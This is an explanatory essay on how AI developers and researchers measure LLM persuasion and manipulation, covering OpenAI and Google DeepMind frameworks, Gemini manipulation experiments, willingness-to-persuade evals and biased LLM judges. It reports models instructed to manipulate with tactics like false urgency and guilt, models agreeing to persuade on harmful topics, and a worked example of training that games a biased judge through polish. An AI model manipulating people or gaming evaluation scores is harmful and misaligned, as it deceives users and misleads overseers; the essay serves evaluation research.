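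It also barely distinguishes between models. GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and deep research all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles. In Dönmez and Falenska's study, crowdworkers had already preferred GPT-3.5's replies in 83% of cases. These are different statistics, but their similarity suggests that raters may be responding to something LLMs have long had in common, such as polished prose.

A five-point scale can also understate how persuasive a model is. OpenAI treats scores well above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. Suppose raters give a fifth of the human replies the top score of 5. A model that earned a 5 for every reply would beat four-fifths of the human replies and tie with the rest, scoring 80%, or 90% if ties count as half. It could not reach the 95th percentile no matter how persuasive its replies were.

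MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, which OpenAI labels "contextual" tests, involve no people. In MakeMePay, OpenAI tells GPT-4o that it has received $100, and the tested model tries to talk it into paying. The unrestricted o3-mini usually got a payment, but the payments averaged only about $11, and it collected 9% of the available money overall. A person in GPT-4o's place might have paid nothing or the full $100.

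### Persuasion in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI rated o3-mini and deep research "medium" for persuasion, the second of four levels in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that risky models need. But OpenAI wrote in the deep research system card that it was reconsidering its approach, because real influence operations often involve repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which rating a single reply doesn't capture.

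In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), would no longer specifically evaluate models' persuasive abilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what the company would use instead: its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

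OpenAI (2026) has since returned to manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. It calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation "exploratory" and favours monitoring after release over testing before it.

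This may change again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for monitoring. A campaign that spreads ordinary messages through hundreds of accounts could do a lot of harm, and no test of a single conversation would reveal it. But monitoring can begin only once people are exposed, and finding the accounts behind a campaign doesn't show how many people it convinced. To know how much a model's messages or conversations change views, a developer needs experiments on people, which it can run before releasing the model.

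### Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. It set a "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) kept manipulation in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, but describes the level as exploratory.

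*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro's effects on people, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal, or read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards they gave their view again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

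The researchers gave Gemini two sets of instructions, one to use manipulative tactics and the other with only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. They used an LLM judge to check its replies for eight tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt. They compared the judge's results with 5,401 human annotations and used it only on the policy conversations, because they had validated it only on that subject.

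Counting manipulative tactics is a poor substitute for measuring their effect. The judge found such tactics in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and 8.8% when it didn't, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in their effects on people's policy views or actions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change. Such appeals may backfire, or Gemini may have used them when a participant was already resisting.

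Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the judge found more manipulative tactics in these than in conversations with real participants. Simulated audiences tend to exaggerate how much people change their views, and this result suggests that they can also change how the persuader behaves.

The studies would be more informative if they reported the average change in belief, in points. For participants who started out opposed to Gemini's goal, Akbulut and colleagues instead counted how many crossed the midpoint of the scale. That method counts a move from 48 to 52 as a success but not a move from 5 to 45.

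The cards are also a demanding comparison, because they too are meant to persuade. In the health studies, Gemini without manipulation instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing views. It may still have strengthened some of those views, since the cards were unusually effective on that subject. Comparing Gemini with a control group that read about something unrelated would show its full effect.

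Results for one subject or country poorly predicted results for others. Gemini had its largest effects in finance and its smallest in health, and participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Even a test on people can mislead if it is too small. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reported no evidence that the new model was more effective at manipulation than earlier ones. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that, on one measure, the average odds of people changing sides had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars were so wide that the data are compatible with both a large increase and none, so they offer little reassurance. Kowal and colleagues think a real increase is the most likely explanation.

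Anthropic's practice is harder to determine. The only Anthropic document in Akbulut and colleagues' list of developers' public documents on manipulation and related subjects is its 2024 experiment with short arguments. People supplied the scores in that experiment, after Anthropic failed to get useful ones from models. Anthropic may have tested newer models since, but results for Claude 3 Opus are a poor guide to how persuasive those models are. Claude Opus 4.6, released two years later, raised more money in conversation than professional fundraisers did.

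### Willingness to persuade

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation that Kowal and colleagues work with, created the Attempt-to-Persuade Eval in 2025 after noticing that models which refused to help with a crime would often agree to persuade someone else to commit it. The test records whether a model *tries* to persuade when asked, on topics from "cake is better than pie" to terrorist recruitment.

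By February 2026, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. Removing two sentences from the prompt, including one telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, lowered Gemini's rate to 75%. A single figure for a model's willingness can therefore mislead unless it is reported with the settings and the prompt.

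A model's willingness to write harmful messages and the effect of those messages on readers both matter. Suppose one model agrees to 90% of harmful requests and moves readers by 1 point when it does, while another agrees to 10% and moves them by 9 points. Both move readers by an average of 0.9 points per request. A test of willingness alone would make the first look nine times as dangerous as the second, and a test of effect alone would reverse that. The second could also become much more dangerous if someone found a way around its refusals.

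### Persuasive style

An older approach scores how persuasive a text *sounds*. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, collected 2,697 pairs, each a short text and an LLM's rewrite of it. Three people judged which text in each pair used more persuasive language, and by how much. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict the average judgment, on a scale from −3 to 3.

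On pairs it was not trained on, the scorer had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human judgments, compared with 0.388 for a rule based on length. That is very good, but the annotators were unusually consistent. They all had degrees in the arts or humanities, and the researchers had work redone if two annotators agreed too little. Ordinary readers would probably disagree more, so their judgments would be harder to predict.

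Pauli and colleagues say they measured persuasive style, not success, so a high score doesn't show that a text would change anyone's mind. Their scorer is useful for detecting unintended changes in style. For example, LLMs that simply paraphrased persuasive texts tended to tone them down, but Llama 3 tended to make their style more persuasive when it had the role of a tabloid journalist.

### Comparison with informed discussion

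In most persuasion tests, a larger effect counts as more worrying, but people also change their minds for good reasons. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) therefore compares the influence of LLMs with that of deliberative polls. In these polls, randomly selected citizens state their views, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then state their views again.

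The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls and had 4,088 people each chat with one of six LLMs, either about some of the proposals or about travel. The LLMs acted as discussion partners and were not instructed to persuade. On average, the views of people who discussed the proposals shifted in similar directions to those of the poll participants. This pattern did not appear among people who discussed travel.

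The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the LLM conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that LLMs may be more sycophantic than human opponents.

People's opinions of the LLMs were again a poor guide to how persuasive the LLMs were. Participants found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities, yet the six models' effects on views didn't differ significantly. However, only about 43 people per model discussed each topic, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

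DeliberationBench can show that an LLM pushes opinion in an unusual direction, which would be a good reason to investigate, but not that the LLM is wrong to do so. The polls are a few years old, and a model might have information that their participants lacked. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the polls.

### How a biased judge turns a tie into a win

The developers have people compare how persuasive texts are, but many researchers use LLM judges, which tend to prefer LLM writing. This preference can substantially affect the results.

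Suppose people and an LLM each write 100 appeals for blood donors, and a researcher pairs them up. In tests on readers, the LLM's appeal works better in 50 pairs and the human's in the other 50. An LLM judge then compares the same pairs. In 60 of them, it picks the appeal that worked better, which is the LLM's in 30 pairs and the human's in 30. In the other 40, it picks the LLM's appeal because the prose is more polished. The judge therefore gives the LLM 70 wins, although its appeals worked better in only 50 pairs.

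This judge is right about 80 of the 100 pairs, made up of the 60 it judges on merit and the 20 of the other 40 in which the LLM's appeal was better. It is far more accurate than GPT-5.5 was at identifying replies that had earned a delta. But a highly accurate judge can still give a biased result if its errors all favour one side. A larger sample would not remove that bias and would only make the wrong result look more certain.

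If style misleads the judge only when one text is more polished than the other, the judge might be right about every pair of appeals written by people. A researcher who tested it only on human writing could then easily miss the problem.

Training a model to raise its score from such a judge would make things worse. Suppose the judge's score equals the appeal's real effect in points plus twice its polish, where polish is rated from 0 to 5.

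| Writer | Effect on readers | Polish | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| LLM before training | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| LLM after training | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| LLM after more training | 4 | 5 | 14 |

Training rewards whatever raises the score, and polish is probably easier to add than an argument that persuades strangers. The first round of training nearly doubles the LLM's score but does not make the appeals any more persuasive to readers. The second round raises the score again but makes the appeals less effective.

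The numbers are made up, but parts of the mechanism are real. In *LLM-REVal*, having an LLM reword human-written papers was enough to raise their scores. Automatic scoring can work well, though. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, using a model to pick replies made the persuaders more effective, but that model had learned from real changes in people's views, and the researchers checked the result on people.

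### Correcting LLM scores with a few human results

A researcher who can't afford to test every message on people can test some of them and use the results to correct the LLM's scores, much as van Loon and Kanopka propose for simulated participants:

corrected average = LLM average on all items + average of (human result − LLM score) on the shared items

The shared items are those with both a human result and an LLM score. The second term estimates how far off the LLM's scores are, and adding it cancels the error on average. This works even if the LLM is badly biased, provided the researcher picks the shared items at random. If the researcher gives people only the messages that the LLM scored highest, the correction may be wrong for the rest.

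Suppose a blood bank has 500 appeals written by an LLM and 500 written by people. A simulated audience predicts how many points each appeal will move readers, and the blood bank tests 50 of each kind on real readers.

| | LLM-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction for all 500 | 14 | 10 |
| Average prediction for the 50 tested | 13 | 10 |
| Average effect on real readers for the 50 tested | 4 | 5 |
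| Human result minus prediction | −9 | −5 |
| Corrected average | 14 − 9 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |

The LLM is 4 points ahead in the uncorrected predictions but 1 point behind in the human results alone. The corrected averages are tied because the predictions suggest that the 50 LLM appeals chosen for testing were slightly weaker than the other 450.

The correction must be calculated separately for each kind of writer. If the blood bank pooled all 100 tested appeals, the average gap would be −7, and the corrected averages would be 14 − 7 = 7 and 10 − 7 = 3. The LLM would still appear to lead by 4 points, because subtracting the same number from both averages doesn't remove a bias toward one kind of writer.

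The simple formula also treats a 1-point difference between predictions as a 1-point difference in real effects. Simulations often exaggerate, so it is usually better to scale the adjustment by a factor *k*:

corrected average = human average on shared items + *k* × (LLM average on all items − LLM average on shared items)

With *k* = 1, this is the same as the first formula. If real effects differ by only half as much as the predictions, *k* should be 0.5, and the corrected average for the LLM's appeals becomes 4 + 0.5 × (14 − 13) = 4.5.

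### How much human testing can an LLM save?

The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the LLM's scores and the human results across items. Suppose *n* items have both, and the LLM has scored so many others that its overall average contains almost no random error. If the human results have a standard deviation of *h* and the LLM's scores one of *m*, then

variance of the corrected average = (*h*² − 2*krhm* + *k*²*m*²) / *n*

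This is smallest when *k* = *rh*/*m*, which gives

smallest variance = (1 − *r*²) × *h*² / *n*

The human results alone would have a variance of *h*²/*n*, so using an LLM can reduce the variance by at most a fraction *r*². The table shows how many human-tested items, with this maximum reduction, would be as informative as 1,000 without an LLM.

| Correlation with human results | Reduction in variance | Human-tested items needed |
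|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 3% | 968 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.85 | 72% | 278 |

The first row roughly describes GPT-5.5 on ChangeMyView. Its kappa was 0.178, which for yes-or-no verdicts on a balanced set of replies means a correlation of 0.18 or slightly more. An LLM that weak is hardly worth including. With *k* = 1, if its scores varied as much as the human results, the variance would be 1 − 0.36 + 1 = 1.64 times as large as with no LLM.

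The correlation in the last row matches the one found for GPT-4's predictions of varied survey experiments, but a researcher can't assume the same correlation for a set of similar messages. The savings also shrink when the LLM has scored few extra items. People tested a tenth of the blood bank's appeals, so the savings there would be a tenth smaller.

Noise in the human results sets another limit. Tappin and Hewitt's estimates suggest that the true effects of health messages have a standard deviation of about 0.02. If 500 people read each message, chance alone gives the measured effects a standard deviation of about 0.045 (1/√500), in the same units. Only a sixth of the variance in the measured effects would then come from real differences between messages, and the rest would come from variation among readers, which no judge of the messages can remove. Even an LLM that knew every true effect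 would have a correlation of just 0.41 with the measured ones, and would save about 17%.

### The cost and ethics of testing on people

Human tests are more affordable for some questions than for others. To detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two models, a developer needs about 1,570 people per model, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Google DeepMind recruited more than six times that number for its manipulation studies. A campaign that wants to find the best of 100 similar appeals may need far more people, because telling similar messages apart can take thousands of readers per message.

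Developers should use people to measure how persuasive a model is, since this requires only a few comparisons and a lot may depend on the answer. LLMs are better for screening large numbers of drafts for obvious failures, such as a message about the wrong disease. Developers should use LLMs to choose among good drafts only if the LLMs have already accurately predicted human results for similar messages.

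Testing on people also raises ethical problems. Akbulut and colleagues invented the investment funds, supplements and charities in their studies so that nobody could lose their savings or take something harmful. An ethics committee oversaw the work, and afterwards participants had to watch a video and pass a quiz about the deception. Such precautions are necessary, but they limit what the results can show, because someone who stakes a $1 bonus on bad advice might be much more careful with a pension.

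Some topics are too dangerous to test even with precautions. Kowal and colleagues argue that researchers can't ethically test how well a model persuades people to support terrorism. Researchers can instead measure whether a model will attempt such persuasion, how well it persuades people on milder subjects, or how well it persuades them towards accurate beliefs, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. But Gemini's effects varied so much between health, finance and politics that results from a safe topic may not carry over to a dangerous one.

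An LLM judge can't fill that gap, because there are no human results to correct it against. A developer can show that its model refuses to persuade people of such things, but should treat the model's persuasiveness if it did comply as unknown rather than small.

### What a study needs to show

Researchers who use LLM scores as evidence of persuasion should have human results for the same topics and models. A new version of the writer or judge model can change the results, as the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Lippert and colleagues' forecasting study showed. The human results should also match the claim, so a claim that a model changes minds should be supported by measured changes in people's views, not just agreement with their ratings.

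If a study compares texts by people with texts by LLMs, the human results should cover both. Researchers should report the judge's error separately for each kind of text, since an average over both can hide a bias that determines the result of the comparison. They should also choose the texts at random, or at least without looking at the judge's scores.

Finally, a study should report separately how well the LLM ranks messages and how well it predicts the size of their effects. For ranking, it should give the rank correlation and its margin of error, which is often wide. With 10 messages, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the judge might be excellent or useless. With 100 messages, the interval is about 0.3 to 0.6. For size, which matters most to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release, the study should give the average predicted and actual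 effects side by side, in the same units.
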